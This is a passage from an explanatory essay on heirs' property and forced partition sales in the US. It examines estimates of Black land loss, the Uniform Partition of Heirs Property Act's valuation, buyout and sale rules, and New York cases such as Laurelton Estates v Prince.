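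Campbell, Giglio and Pathak (2011), in *Forced Sales and House Prices*, found an average foreclosure discount of about 27 percent. The discount was larger for cheap houses in cheap neighbourhoods, and they thought vandalism might be the reason. They also found that houses sold after an owner's death brought lower prices, apparently because older owners had maintained them poorly. Heirs' property that had been neglected in this way would sell for less however the court sold it.

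The foreclosure figures therefore do not apply directly to partition. A farm that relatives have looked after may lose less value than a foreclosed property, while property sold at short notice in a cash auction could lose more. The Vermont house in *Morcroft* sold for its full asking price, so a court sale does not always bring a low price. A discount of 20 to 30 percent at a poorly advertised auction is plausible, but that estimate is inferred from other kinds of sale.

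### Do Black owners lose more?

Mitchell and colleagues also propose that Black and other minority owners may suffer a "double discount", losing the usual amount in a forced sale and then more because of their race.

Some researchers hypothesize that Black owners receive less than white owners in forced sales, but they knew of no study comparing the two. They suggest that Black relatives are less able to bid because they have less wealth on average and may face discrimination from lenders. Since relatives are often among the few bidders at a partition auction, the price could then fall. Officials might also conduct sales of Black-owned land dishonestly. One county official in Mississippi told the researchers that the county had offered tax-delinquent land to a few investment firms in turn instead of auctioning it publicly. However, this was a tax sale rather than a partition sale, and the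 official's account did not compare Black and white owners.

Mitchell and colleagues also compare two disputes in Madison, Wisconsin, in which public bodies wanted property that they had the legal power to take. The owners of a popular student bar hired lobbyists and ran a publicity campaign. They settled for $2.1 million, although an independent appraiser had valued the bar at $1.1 million. In the other dispute, the city first offered four minority landlords $1.37 million for seven apartment buildings assessed at $2.27 million. It later raised its offers, but never to the assessed value. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that property prices had been falling, so the final offers may have been fair.

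The comparison fits a discount for race, but it also fits one for having less money or influence. Patricia Munch found in a study of urban renewal in Chicago that owners of expensive parcels received more than market value and owners of cheap ones received less. If Black families get lower prices because they cannot afford to bid, poor white families should get lower prices too. Researchers would have to compare sales of similar land by Black and white owners of similar wealth to separate the two explanations.

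Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the Associated Press's investigations of Black land loss "suggest, but do not prove" that Black owners received less than white owners would have. The evidence that forced sales lower prices in general is much stronger.

### How much land did Black families lose?

The Uniform Law Commission says that African Americans acquired 16 to 19 million acres of farmland between the end of the Civil War and 1920, and still owned about seven million in 2010. That would be a fall of roughly 56 to 63 percent. *Black Land Loss* (Francis, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) reports a much steeper decline of nearly 90 percent between 1910 and 1997. A 90 percent fall from 16 million acres would leave 1.6 million.

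The gap arises largely because surveys differ on how much land Black families still own. In their online appendix, Francis and colleagues report that the US Department of Agriculture found two million acres of Black-owned farmland in 1988 and almost eight million in 1999. Ownership is very unlikely to have quadrupled in eleven years, and they doubt the second figure because it is hard to reconcile with other reports of continuing land loss. But they also think the Census of Agriculture, which they used for their own estimate, missed some Black-owned land. In 1978 it counted about four million acres in farms that Black farmers fully or partly owned, while another survey found six million acres of Black-owned farmland and four million more outside farms. Black families clearly lost a great deal of land, but the total is uncertain by millions of acres.

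Francis and colleagues also estimate that the loss from 1920 to 1997 has a present, compounded value of about $326 billion. In The New Republic, they described this as the wealth and income that families lost from the land. The estimate therefore covers much more than the difference between auction and market prices, because it includes what families could have gained from the land in the decades after they lost it.

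The estimate covers 17 states. The 1920 county figures recorded the land Black farmers operated, not the land they owned, so Francis and colleagues used national proportions to estimate ownership. Later censuses grouped Black farmers with other non-white farmers, so the estimate probably overstates the remaining Black acreage and understates the loss.

The $326 billion estimate of land lost by Black farmers in the US covers land lost for every reason. The Poultry Site's *Study finds US black farmers lost $326 bln worth of land* (2022) reports that the study listed discriminatory lending by the Department of Agriculture and forced sales of heirs' property among the causes. Because the estimate starts from the decline in total acreage, it also includes land that families sold willingly.

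### Were partition sales a leading cause?

According to the Uniform Law Commission, scholars and advocates agree that partition sales were a leading cause of involuntary Black land loss. The Commission cites legal scholarship and many newspaper investigations, including *Torn from the Land*, a 2001 Associated Press series. These sources show that outsiders bought small shares of land that families had owned for generations, then forced its sale. But the Commission doesn't say how many acres were sold this way, and without court data nobody can say whether more land was lost to partition than to the other causes.

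Mitchell lists several other important causes: violence, discrimination, foreclosure, tax sales, eminent domain (in which a government takes land for public use) and adverse possession (in which an occupier gains ownership over time). The record of discrimination by the Department of Agriculture is unusually detailed. Two class actions over its treatment of Black farmers between 1981 and 1996 led to nearly 34,000 successful claims. Mitchell thinks these farmers lost at least several hundred thousand acres because of the discrimination, though that is also an estimate.

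Families can also lose heirs' property without a partition suit. Gorey reports Heather Way's finding that heirs' property made up more than half of property-tax foreclosures in Dallas and Tarrant counties in Texas. An owner who cannot prove title may be unable to claim tax relief and then lose the home over an unpaid tax bill. Counting all lost heirs' property as partition sales would therefore overstate the effect of partition.

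A count of court-ordered sales would miss some of partition's effect, because relatives who expect to lose in court may sell privately at a low price instead. Mitchell and colleagues cite an estimate from the early 1980s that 41 percent of Black-owned land in the southeastern states was heirs' property. If that is roughly right, a large amount of land was exposed to partition, but the estimate does not measure how much families lost.

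The sources are also less independent than they look. Thomas Mitchell was the principal drafter of the Commission's model law, and he co-wrote both the double-discount article and the $326 billion study. He carefully acknowledges several limits of his work, but agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than agreement among separate researchers would be. The evidence supports the claim that partition sales were a recurring and serious cause of Black land loss, but it is not yet enough to rank them against foreclosure or lending discrimination.

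### Other families

Heirs' property is common among poor families of every race. The Uniform Law Commission describes how Mexican-Americans in New Mexico and other states lost hundreds of thousands of acres after the Mexican-American War. Their communities had owned the land collectively, but much of it was wrongly treated as a tenancy in common, and courts then ordered it sold. Most of it sold for far below market value, partly because residents had little cash to bid.

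Case studies suggest that owners in Appalachia worry that a relative will sell to a wealthy buyer who will then force a sale. Researchers have suggested that heirs' property helps keep families there poor, though the Commission presents this as a hypothesis. Owners in Maine call such land "heir-locked". Some of it had little value fifty or sixty years ago but now lies in the path of development, which gives outsiders a reason to look for a relative willing to sell.

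The problem also affects families in cities, including working-class owners of Brooklyn brownstones, according to The Nation. City families seldom have land that a court could divide, and rising prices in gentrifying neighbourhoods make it harder for relatives to buy one another out.

Gragg told Gorey about two brothers she had worked with, aged 18 and 23, who were living in their grandmother's house, where they had grown up. When their grandmother died, they became co-owners with her widower, who moved away, remarried and filed for partition. The brothers could not afford to buy his share, and the suit put them at risk of homelessness. This is one lawyer's account, and it leaves out how the case ended. The widower, like Daniel, was a co-owner who no longer lived in the house, not a speculator.

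## What does the Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act change?

The Uniform Law Commission approved the Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act in July 2010 and recommended it to every state. According to Mitchell, states had barely changed their partition laws since the 1800s. Where a state has adopted the Act, a co-owner of inherited land can still sue to end the co-ownership, but the judge must follow steps in a set order. The judge first decides whether the Act covers the land and what the land is worth. Relatives who want to keep the land can then buy out whoever asked for a sale. If they cannot, the judge divides the land unless there is a strong reason against it. A sale comes last, and a broker normally handles it on the open market.

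### Which land counts

The Act applies only to tenancies in common, and only if three things are true on the day someone files suit:

- The owners have no written agreement, binding all of them, about how to partition the land.
- At least one owner got their title from a relative, living or dead.
- Relatives hold at least 20 percent of the interests or make up at least 20 percent of the owners, or one person who got title from a relative holds at least 20 percent.

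Despite the name, heirs' property can include shares left by will or given by a living relative, such as an aunt, as well as shares inherited without a will. Ruth and Daniel's house qualifies easily. A house that two friends bought together does not, and neither does one that two siblings bought from a stranger. But if one of those siblings later gave her share to her daughter, the house would become heirs' property.

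The 20 percent tests can keep a family's property under the Act after most of the family has sold. If a company buys 13 of the 16 grandchildren's shares in the farm, the three remaining cousins hold 3/16 of it, or 18.75 percent, which is too little to meet the test based on shares. But they are three of the four owners, so the farm still qualifies on the number of relatives. A buyer might avoid this by putting each of the 13 shares in a separate company, so that the cousins are again three of 16 owners, or 18.75 percent. A judge might refuse to count the companies separately, but nothing in the definition requires that.

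In every partition case, the judge has to decide whether the land is heirs' property, and an owner can challenge a final order if the judge did not. This matters to relatives who have no lawyer and have never heard of the Act.

### Notice and valuation

Owners can use these rights only if they know about the suit. When a plaintiff cannot find some of them, the court may allow a published notice instead, which a distant cousin is unlikely to see. If the plaintiff asks to publish notice and the court finds that the land may be heirs' property, the Act also requires a conspicuous sign on the land within ten days of that finding. The sign must state that a partition suit has begun and identify the court and the property. A cousin who lives nearby may see it, but one in another state probably won't. Batra (2017), in *Improving the Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act*, argues that plaintiffs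 should also have to search harder for missing owners.

The judge then appoints a licensed appraiser with no stake in the case, who values the land as if one person owned all of it. The court notifies the owners within ten days of receiving the appraisal, and they have 30 days to object. The judge holds a hearing even if nobody objects, and can consider other evidence of the land's value at the hearing. The judge must do this before considering whether to divide or sell the land.

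The owners can avoid an appraisal if they all agree on a value or on a cheaper method, such as averaging two brokers' opinions. This is impossible if even one of them can't be found. The model Act also lets a judge skip the appraisal if it would cost more than it is worth as evidence. New Jersey left out that exception when it adopted the Act, according to the text in the NJ State Law Library's *Legislative History Checklist* (2025). Owners of a cheap plot there may have to pay for an appraisal even if it costs much of what the land is worth.

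The court's valuation sets both the buyout price and the first asking price in a sale, which gives owners some reason not to argue for an extreme value. A cousin who hopes to buy would like a low valuation, but if the buyout falls through, the land may go on the market at that price.

### The buyout

Once the judge has set the value, the court notifies the owners that anyone who did not ask for a sale may buy the shares of everyone who did. Those eligible have 45 days to elect to buy and then at least 60 more to pay. The buyout must cover all of those shares, so relatives who can afford only some of them cannot complete it.

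Owners who asked for division or made no request cannot lose their shares in this round. The Uniform Law Commission reasons that only owners who request a sale have already accepted money in place of the land. An outside investor therefore cannot use this round to take shares from relatives who want to stay.

The rule also makes forcing a sale riskier, because any co-owner who asks for one puts their own share up for purchase. If nobody has asked for a sale and the judge finds that dividing the land would do too much harm, the Act requires the judge to dismiss the case rather than order a sale.

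In an example from the Uniform Law Commission's comments, Greenacre is worth $100,000. John owns 10 percent and asks for a sale, so the price of his share is $10,000. Three relatives elect to buy it. Betty owns 25 percent, George 20 percent, and Harriet 15 percent. The owners of the remaining 30 percent do not take part.

The three buyers hold 60 percent between them. Betty can therefore buy 25/60 of John's share for $4,166.67, George 20/60 for $3,333.33 and Harriet 15/60 for $2,500. Betty and George pay on time, but Harriet does not. Betty and George then have 20 more days to keep the buyout from failing. Each must pay the full $2,500 for Harriet's part, even though they may end up sharing it. Both pay, so the court divides Harriet's part between them in proportion to their original holdings, 25 to 20, and refunds the excess.

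| | Betty | George |
|---|---|---|
| Original share of Greenacre | 25% | 20% |
| First payment | $4,166.67 | $3,333.33 |
| Second payment | $2,500.00 | $2,500.00 |
| Refund | $1,111.11 | $1,388.89 |
| Total cost | $5,555.56 | $4,444.44 |
| Share gained in the first round | 4.167% | 3.333% |
| Share gained in the second round | 1.389% | 1.111% |
| Final share of Greenacre | 30.556% | 24.444% |

Harriet's part was a quarter of John's 10 percent, or 2.5 percent of Greenacre. Betty takes 25/45 of that and George takes 20/45. They end up with those same fractions of John's whole share, as they would have if Harriet had never elected to buy. Harriet keeps her own 15 percent, and John leaves with his $10,000.

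The second round helps only relatives with spare cash. Betty at one point needed $6,666.67 for a purchase that finally cost her $5,555.56. If neither she nor George had found another $2,500 in time, Harriet's default would have ended the whole buyout. New Jersey allows 45 days for this round instead of 20. The uniform act's minimum periods add up to 125 days, and the drafters expected a buyout to take no more than four to six months from the valuation.

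Co-owners who are not relatives can also use the Act's buyout. If an investor had bought Betty's 25 percent before John sued, the investor could have bought part of John's share on the same terms.

### Does the price reward speculators?

John would probably get less than $10,000 if he sold his share privately. A 10 percent owner cannot control the land, and any cotenant may sue at any time, so valuers usually apply a discount for each problem. The Uniform Law Commission concedes that the Act's price "likely overvalues" his share. It says it left out the discounts to keep the calculation simple and to compensate John for having to sell to his cotenants once he has asked for a sale.

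The speculator who paid $3,000 for a sixteenth of the $100,000 farm could still profit by asking for a sale. He would receive $6,250, a gain of $3,250 before legal costs, but he could have gained roughly $30,700 from the auction described earlier. If all 15 cousins join the buyout, each pays about $417 and the family owns the whole farm again.

The drafters' second reason fits John better than it fits the speculator, who may have wanted a quick profit and is happy to sell to the cousins. A state could limit the speculator to recovering what he paid for his share. Judges would then have to establish the purchase price of each share, and shares that passed by gift or inheritance have no purchase price. A discount for every seller would be easier to apply, but it would also take money from relatives who just want to leave.

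The full price may discourage speculation by making relatives less willing to sell cheaply. The granddaughter who accepted $3,000 might have held out for more if she had known that she could ask for a sale herself and perhaps receive $6,250. But her legal bill could easily use up the difference, so the speculator could still offer her less than $6,250.

### Can the family afford it?

A price that favors sellers is harder for buyers to pay. White (2023), in *The Anticommons Intersection of Heirs Property and Gentrification*, warns that a developer could buy a share and ask for a sale, knowing that the relatives cannot afford the buyout. Banks rarely lend against a cotenant's share, so the drafters expected relatives to use savings or other family money. They thought the cost would often be manageable if several people shared it.

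Whether a co-owner can afford the buyout depends mostly on the size of the share for sale. Betty and George needed a few thousand dollars each. In *Ark Land*, where the company owned 67.5 percent, the heirs would have needed $337,500 if the court had valued the land at the $500,000 that the company agreed to pay. Ruth would need $150,000 for Daniel's half of a $300,000 house. She would also have to pay before the court made her the sole owner, so she could not easily borrow against the whole house to raise the money.

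The buyout therefore protects relatives much better against someone who buys a tiny share than against someone who has already bought most of the land. The model act gives relatives at least 60 days to pay, and a judge can allow them longer to find the money. New Jersey's version requires them to pay within 60 days.

### Owners who never respond

If the first buyout succeeds, the owners who were eligible to buy can also ask to buy the shares of defendants who received the complaint but never appeared in court. They must ask within 45 days of the original buyout notice, and the judge can refuse. The price is again based on the court's valuation, with no minority discount.

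This could help a family with dozens of inactive owners. Fewer owners make a later division easier, and the absent relatives receive money instead of a tiny share of the land. But the court can then sell the share of a person who never asked to leave. The Uniform Law Commission cautions judges against assuming that silent owners do not care. Some do not believe a court can take their share, others think resisting is useless, and many cannot afford a lawyer.

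### Division or sale

If the buyout fails, or an owner still wants division after it, the judge must divide the land unless this would cause "great" or "manifest" prejudice to the owners as a group. Each state chooses one of the two words. The judge has to consider seven factors:

1. whether it is practicable to divide the land among the owners;
2. whether the separate parcels would be worth materially less than the whole, given the conditions under which a court sale would probably take place;
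3. how long an owner and the relatives who held the land earlier have owned or occupied it;
4. an owner's sentimental attachment to the land, including its ancestral value;
5. how an owner lawfully uses the land, and how much harm it would do that owner to stop;
6. how far the owners have paid their shares of the taxes, insurance and other costs, or have improved and maintained the land;
7. any other relevant factor.

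The court cannot decide the case on one factor alone. This rules out the economics-only test and follows the broader approach of *Delfino* and *Ark Land*, but without giving attachment the priority it had in *Ark Land*. Ruth's taxes and roof repairs would now be evidence for division as well as debts to settle afterwards. But if she had locked Daniel out of the house, she could not rely on her use of it, because that use would be unlawful.

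Under the Act, the judge divides the land unless division would cause manifest prejudice, so weak evidence on both sides should favour the owners who want to stay. This conflicts with White's view that the burden of proving manifest prejudice is an obstacle for owners who want to block a sale. White's concern about the cost of lawyers is more persuasive. The Act's seven factors give a family more to argue, but someone still has to gather the evidence and present it in court.

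Under the second factor, judges must allow for the low prices that auctions often bring. But most sales under the Act take place on the open market, where a broker might get the full market value, and the prospect of a higher price weakens the financial case for dividing the land.

The Act also makes it easier to divide land with many owners. If two or more of them ask to combine their shares, the judge has to approve. The 15 cousins could take one large parcel together and leave the speculator a small one, so the judge would create two parcels instead of 16. Owners nobody can find share a single parcel.

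Judges can also order owelty, which the Uniform Law Commission thinks courts have neglected. A judge may not order it merely because one owner is willing to pay for a better parcel if the land can be divided fairly without it. Where state law already allows it, a judge may also divide part of the land and sell the rest.

### Selling on the open market

If the judge orders a sale, the owners have ten days to agree on a broker. If they can't agree, the judge appoints one. The broker must first offer the land for at least the court's valuation. If a buyer offers that much within a reasonable time, the broker reports the offer to the court within seven days and the sale can go ahead. Any owner who buys the land, including the speculator, gets credit for their own share, so Ruth would need only $150,000 to buy a $300,000 house, before costs.

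Batra describes a case in which this procedure might have saved a family a lot of money. Johnny Rivers had lived all his 69 years on 17 acres near Charleston, South Carolina. A relative he had never met wanted to sell a share, and the court ordered a sale of the whole tract. An investor bought it at auction for $910,000 and resold it eight months later for $3 million. Some of the increase may have come from changes in the market or in the plans for the land. But if an appraiser had valued it at close to $3 million, a broker could not have first offered it for $910,000.

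The court's valuation is only a temporary minimum price, so a family can still lose its land for less. If no offer reaches the valuation within a reasonable time, the judge holds a hearing and can accept the highest offer, set a new value and keep the land on the market, or order an auction or a sale by sealed bids. The judge can also order an auction or sealed bids from the start, after finding that this would bring the owners more money and be in their best interest as a group.

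The Act also has no rule against making a family pay the other side's legal fees, though the Uniform Law Commission criticises the practice. The court took lawyers' fees out of the Rivers family's sale proceeds, and Rivers himself received only about $30,000. Batra would exempt owners who opposed the sale from paying the plaintiff's fees. He would also require mediation, because some partition suits begin with a family quarrel that a division or sale may not resolve.

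### The limits of the Act

Under the Act, any co-owner can still sue for partition, even a stranger with a tiny share. Owners also remain free to sell their shares to any buyer, according to Sternecky's (2026) Uniform Law Commission testimony to Rhode Island's legislature.

The Act does not apply if all the owners have agreed in writing, before or after the suit begins, on how to partition the land. A will or deed that merely names several owners does not count as an agreement. Relatives can use an agreement to give themselves better terms, such as two years to pay for a buyout, but they could also sign away the Act's protections without understanding them. A speculator still cannot avoid the Act by persuading only some of the relatives, because every owner has to agree.

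The Act doesn't cover land that belongs to a company, partnership or trust, or land held in joint tenancy. If Ruth and Daniel owned the house as joint tenants, Daniel could ask for a sale under the state's ordinary partition law, and Ruth would not have the Act's right to buy his half. If he severed the joint tenancy before anyone filed suit, the Act would cover the house, since both siblings got their title from their mother. Ruth would lose her right of survivorship but gain the chance to buy him out at the court's valuation. If three family members were joint tenants and one severed, that could be enough to bring the property under the Act, even if the other two remained joint tenants with each other.

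## Has the Act reduced forced sales?

Researchers at the Urban Institute concluded in 2026 that state laws based on the Act had helped reduce forced sales. The size of the effect is hard to measure because partition suits are difficult to find in court records and a fall in sales can have other causes. New York's version is stricter than the model, and in 2025 an appeal court there used it to stop a sale altogether.

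### Which states have adopted it

Nevada adopted the Act first, in 2011, and Georgia followed in 2012, according to the table *Present Enactment Status of the Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act*. *Understanding and Quantifying Heirs' Property in New York City and Their Implications* (Bazile, 2026) cites a Uniform Law Commission count of 26 states by August 2025. Rhode Island, whose governor signed the Act on June 19, 2026, appears to be the 27th, since the General Assembly's *New law to protect against loss of inherited family homes* (2026) mentions 26 other states that have it. The bill as introduced would take effect on January 1, 2027, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

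Isiah DiPina, a law student, told Rhode Island legislators that his family had lost his uncle's home in North Providence in a partition sale after the relatives could not agree on who should own it. The home had no mortgage and had been in the family for nearly 40 years. DiPina said the Act would have given his father the right to buy out his siblings at an appraised price.

North Carolina has not adopted the Act. A House committee approved a bill on May 6, 2025 and sent it to the rules committee, and the UNC School of Government lists no action since. LegiPlex's *North Carolina Senate Bill S317* (2025) shows no action on the Senate version since March 2025. The Kentucky General Assembly's *Senate Bill 23* (2026) would have adopted the Act and created a fund for research on heirs' property, but it did not advance after its introduction in January.

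According to the Center for Public Integrity, California, Virginia, Maryland and Washington, D.C., have expanded the law beyond the model Act. California's rules now cover tenancies in common whether or not the owners are related, so they would protect two friends who bought a house together.

### How common are partition suits?

Michael Neal, Matthew Pruitt and John Walsh wrote the Urban Institute's study, which focuses on Georgia, especially Atlanta. According to Accounting Today's *With $243B in wealth at risk, here's how to spot heirs' property*, they found that the Act's effectiveness can depend on surrounding legal and economic conditions. In Atlanta, heirs' property tends to be in gentrifying areas, where average incomes have risen most.

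Changes in house prices make the Act's effect hard to isolate. Rising prices give speculators more reason to buy a share and make it more expensive for relatives to buy the share back. Georgia adopted the Act in 2012, just as American house prices were starting to recover from the crash, so comparing forced sales before and after that year would mix the effect of the law with the effect of the market. A stronger test would compare Georgia neighborhoods with similar ones in a state without the Act over the same years, using a reliable count of partition suits in both states.

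Such counts are scarce. The Center for Public Integrity describes a study from Alcorn State University in which 18 attorneys said that partition suits were rare in Alabama, Georgia and Kentucky. The researchers also found relatively few cases, partly because they lacked accessible data.

Heirs' property is not rare in those states. LiKEN's *Examining the Efficacy of the Uniform Partition of Heirs' Property Act* identifies 62,806 parcels there, covering roughly 889,000 acres, with a total assessed land value of $1.3 billion. The average parcel is about 14 acres, with its land assessed at about $20,700.

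The attorneys called partition suits rare in Kentucky, which doesn't have the Act, as well as in Georgia and Alabama, which do. Low land values may therefore explain the rarity better than the Act's effect on speculators. A speculator who bought a $20,700 parcel at auction for 30 percent less than its value would gain about $6,200, and a lawsuit could easily cost more than that. Assessed values often understate market prices, though, and a few parcels near a city or the coast may be worth suing over.

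Eighteen lawyers' impressions are weak evidence, and court records leave out private sales. Still, the lawyers' answers are a reason to be cautious about the claim that partition sales were a leading cause of Black land loss. But partition suits may have been more common in earlier decades, when families lost most of that land.

### New York City's $4 billion estimate

Bazile's study for the Center for NYC Neighborhoods, a housing nonprofit, found many more cases. The researchers searched the electronic court filings for March to July 2024 and identified 182 partition cases that probably involved heirs' property. The average property was worth $1,140,881, about 55 times the value of the average parcel in the three southern states. More than half of the properties were in Brooklyn.

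A second search, covering April to October 2024, found 164 cases. The two search periods overlap by four months, but the search of the longer period found fewer cases. The first rate works out to about 437 suits a year and the second to about 281. Bazile's estimate of roughly 350 is near the middle. The researchers had to look for words such as "heirs" and "intestate" in the filings, so the total depends a good deal on how they searched.

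The study's lower figure of about $400 million in property at risk each year is 350 suits multiplied by an average value of $1.14 million. Bazile suggests that a more realistic figure approaches $4 billion, because only a small percentage of heirs' property matters reach court, but she shows no calculation. At the same average value, $4 billion would mean about 3,500 homes a year, ten for every one in a lawsuit.

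The figure of 3,500 homes at risk each year in the city alone is hard to reconcile with the study's other estimates. The Housing Assistance Council estimated that New York State has 9,379 heirs' properties, and the researcher Rebecca Dobbs counted 12,388. The 3,500 homes would be more than a quarter of Dobbs's total for the whole state. Bazile argues that both methods miss many homes, because the dead owner's name often stays on the record or an investor's company has already replaced it. This is a good reason to think the state has more heirs' property than they found, but it does not show how much is at risk in a given year.

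Even the $400 million is more than families would lose, because it counts the full value of every house, including any part that an investor already owns, and the owners would get most of that money back in a sale. If all 350 houses went to auction and sold for 20 to 30 percent less than their value, the loss would be about $80 million to $120 million before fees. The Center is also trying to raise $10 million to lend to owners of heirs' property, which gives it a reason to favor a large figure.

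The researchers flagged 23 of the 164 cases in the second search as likely predatory, mainly because a company was involved. This test is imperfect, since a speculator can buy in his own name and a family can own a company. If it is roughly right, about 86 percent of the cases were not predatory, and most of those were probably disputes between relatives.

Every case in the study dates from 2024, more than four years after New York's Act took effect, so the study cannot show whether the number of suits rose or fell. Bazile recommends reviewing all partition cases since 2019. That should be easier for recent years, because in 2025 New York began requiring plaintiffs to label partition cases when they file them.

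### An investor and a daughter in Queens

*Laurelton Estates, LLC v Prince* (Wan, 2025) shows how New York's version of the Act worked in one of these disputes. Diane Prince grew up in a Queens house that her mother had owned since 1970. Her mother's former husband owned the other half, which his son inherited and transferred to a company. An investor, Laurelton Estates, bought that half for $70,000. In August 2020 it bought a quarter from Anthony Jeffers, the mother's other heir, for $66,000 and sued for partition and a sale. Prince owned the remaining quarter, and her son lived in the house.

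New York's Act had been in force for eight months, but neither side mentioned it in the pleadings. The judge treated the suit as an ordinary partition and appointed a referee, who found that Prince owed the investor $2,000 a month for the use of the house. The judge approved a sale in January 2022. The court did not order the settlement conference that the Act requires until August 2022.

New York added this conference to the model Act. Both sides must negotiate in good faith, and if the judge finds that the plaintiff did not, the judge must dismiss the suit. New York also added what an owner paid for their share to the factors that judges weigh.

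The parties met seven times between September 2022 and May 2023. They used an appraisal of $695,000 as a benchmark and agreed that the house had $82,721 in unpaid property taxes. The table shows roughly what each share was worth under the investor's approach, with the monthly charge counted up to the last conference.

| | Investor's 75% | Prince's 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the appraised value | $521,250 | $173,750 |
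| After unpaid taxes | $459,000 | $153,000 |
| After about $67,000 for Prince's use of the house | $526,000 | $86,000 |
| Investor's final offer | Sell for $500,000 | Buy for $125,000 |
| Prince's final offer | Buy for $300,000 | None |

On these figures, both of the investor's offers were slightly generous. The investor had also given Prince time to get the appraisal, and its lawyer at every conference had authority to settle. But the referee who ran the conferences concluded that the investor had not negotiated in good faith, and the trial judge dismissed the suit in November 2023. The Appellate Division, New York's intermediate appeal court, upheld the dismissal in October 2025.

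Wan explained that good faith under the Act requires more than attending and making offers. The parties must look for a settlement that is fair given all the factors a judge would weigh in choosing between division and sale. The investor had never indicated that it considered the family's fifty years in the house, Prince's attachment to it or the harm to her son if he had to leave. It had not made enough allowance for the $136,000 it had paid, which Prince's $300,000 offer would have more than doubled. Wan also thought the investor's early motions appeared calculated to give it an advantage in the negotiations, since it kept relying on the $2,000 a month it had won before any conference took place.

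The investor had argued that the court should borrow its standard from foreclosure cases, where New York also requires settlement conferences and where, according to the investor, a party only has to take part meaningfully. Wan answered that the two laws are worded differently. A lender that negotiates in bad faith may forfeit interest or pay a penalty, while a partition plaintiff who does so must lose the suit. That difference could also have supported the investor, because a harsh penalty is a reason to define bad faith narrowly. The wording about fairness is the stronger ground for the decision.

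The opinion leaves investors unsure how large a discount they must offer. Clarke (2025), in *The Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act After 'Laurelton'*, calls the decision "sweeping" and says New York's process is designed to limit the right to seek partition. Clarke was the investor's lawyer, but his description of New York's law is fair.

The model Act probably would not have saved Prince's house. Under its buyout provision, she would have had to pay $521,250 for the investor's share, and the most she offered was $300,000. If she could not raise the rest, the judge would have had to consider dividing the property and, because it was a single house, would very likely have ordered a sale. Her victory is therefore evidence for New York's additions to the Act rather than for the rules that most other states have adopted.

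The dismissal prevented a sale but did not end the co-ownership. Prince kept her one-quarter share and the investor kept its three quarters.

Bazile reports that New York's settlement conferences had limited success because courts were unsure how to apply the Act and speculators made enough money to tolerate losing some houses. In 2024 the state went further and passed a law that prevents speculators from starting a partition suit if they acquired their share from an heir. The law also lets heirs who want to keep the home buy a share on the terms offered to the speculator. With that right in 2020, Prince could have bought Jeffers's quarter for $66,000 instead of its appraised value of $173,750.

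### A brother and sister in Manhattan

New York's legislators were mainly worried about speculators, but the Act also covers disputes between relatives. In *Williams v Williams* (2026), the Appellate Division, First Department, ruled on a dispute over a Manhattan apartment that a mother had left equally to her children, Tiffany and Gary Williams. Tiffany said that her brother's violence and threats had driven her out in 2014. In February 2024, she sued to force a sale. The trial judge ruled that the Act did not apply and ordered a public auction.

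The appeal court reversed that part of the decision in June 2026. The apartment met the statutory definition, even though no speculator was involved, because it was a home, both siblings had inherited from their mother, and they had no agreement about partition. The court sent the case back for a settlement conference and an independent appraisal. It left in place the finding that Gary had ousted his sister and owed her damages.

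The result is awkward because the Act's procedures gave more time to a man who had shut out his co-owner. Tiffany may still do better under the Act than at a public auction, and she keeps her claim for damages. But she had to begin a process more than two years after filing suit that should have started soon after she filed.

Another department of the same court decided that property owned entirely by a trust and a company cannot be heirs' property, according to Cullen and Dykman (2026), the law firm that represented the winning side. A family that moves its land into a trust to avoid future co-ownership problems may therefore lose the Act's protection against another owner.

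### Objections to the Act

Critics worry that judges will overlook the Act, as the trial court in Queens did at first. In *Maspeth Place Corp. v Walcott-Francis*, published by the New York State Courts, a referee had also finished a report before anyone followed the mandatory steps. The judge refused to confirm the report and scheduled a settlement conference. Courts do correct the mistake, but usually because an owner or a lawyer has pointed it out, so an owner who doesn't know about the Act and has no lawyer could lose the house before a court corrects it.

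Free legal help is growing, though it reaches only some families. According to Bazile, more than a dozen organizations in New York City offer it to homeowners at risk of losing their homes. *New law clinic in Georgia aims to keep owners of heirs' property* (Homan, 2026) describes a free clinic that Georgia State University opened in August 2026. Congress Docket lists a federal bill that would fund grants toward surveys, title reports and legal fees in places that have adopted the Act.

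Paying for buyouts is a harder problem. The Biden administration committed $67 million to low-interest loans that owners of heirs' property could use to clear their titles and resolve ownership disputes. The Center for Public Integrity notes that some critics doubt whether families should go into debt for land whose value may be more emotional than monetary. New York's 2024 law reduces the amount heirs need to borrow by letting them match a speculator's low price. In most other states, relatives must still pay the share's full appraised value.

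The extra steps also take time. The Queens suit lasted more than five years, compared with fourteen months for the Vermont sale in *Morcroft*. But the delay in Queens came partly from a failure to follow the Act. Two years of the suit passed before the first settlement conference, which New York law requires within 60 days of a request for a judge to take up the case.

Any delay costs a relative who wants cash, even one who has done nothing wrong. Suppose the Act makes Daniel wait six months longer for his $150,000 half of the house. At a discount rate of five percent, the wait costs him about $3,600. An auction at 20 percent below market value would cost him $30,000, so he should prefer to wait. The delay would have to last about four and a half years to cost him as much. Few cases should take that long if the court follows the steps from the start, but the Queens case did.

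The Act also doesn't prevent tax sales, because it applies only to partition. Bazile reports that many New York families lose inherited homes to tax or mortgage foreclosure. A successful buyout can help indirectly, because fewer owners with a clear title may find it easier to claim tax relief or borrow to pay the bill. A dismissal doesn't help in this way, and the suit against Prince ended without any arrangement for paying the $82,721 in taxes owed on the house.

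## How can one joint tenant end the right of survivorship alone?

Prince could leave her quarter of the Queens house to her son because she and the investor were tenants in common. A joint tenant would first have to sever the joint tenancy, which she can do in most of the English-speaking world without the other owners' consent, and in some places without telling them.

Frances and Jack Riddle, the couple in the California Court of Appeal's *Riddle v. Harmon* (1980), had bought land as joint tenants. Several months before her death, Frances hired a lawyer to plan her estate. She was distressed when he told her that the land would go to Jack when she died, and she asked him to end the joint tenancy. He drew up a deed in which she granted an undivided half of the land to herself and stated that the purpose was to end the joint tenancy. He also drew up a will that disposed of that half. She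 signed both on December 8, 1975, and died 20 days later.

The trial judge gave the land to Jack. Another California court had held in *Clark v. Carter* (1968) that a joint tenant could not sever with a deed to herself, because a transfer needs one person to give and another to receive. Justice Poché, who wrote the *Riddle* opinion, traced this two-person requirement to a medieval ceremony in which the old owner handed the new one a lump of earth or a twig.

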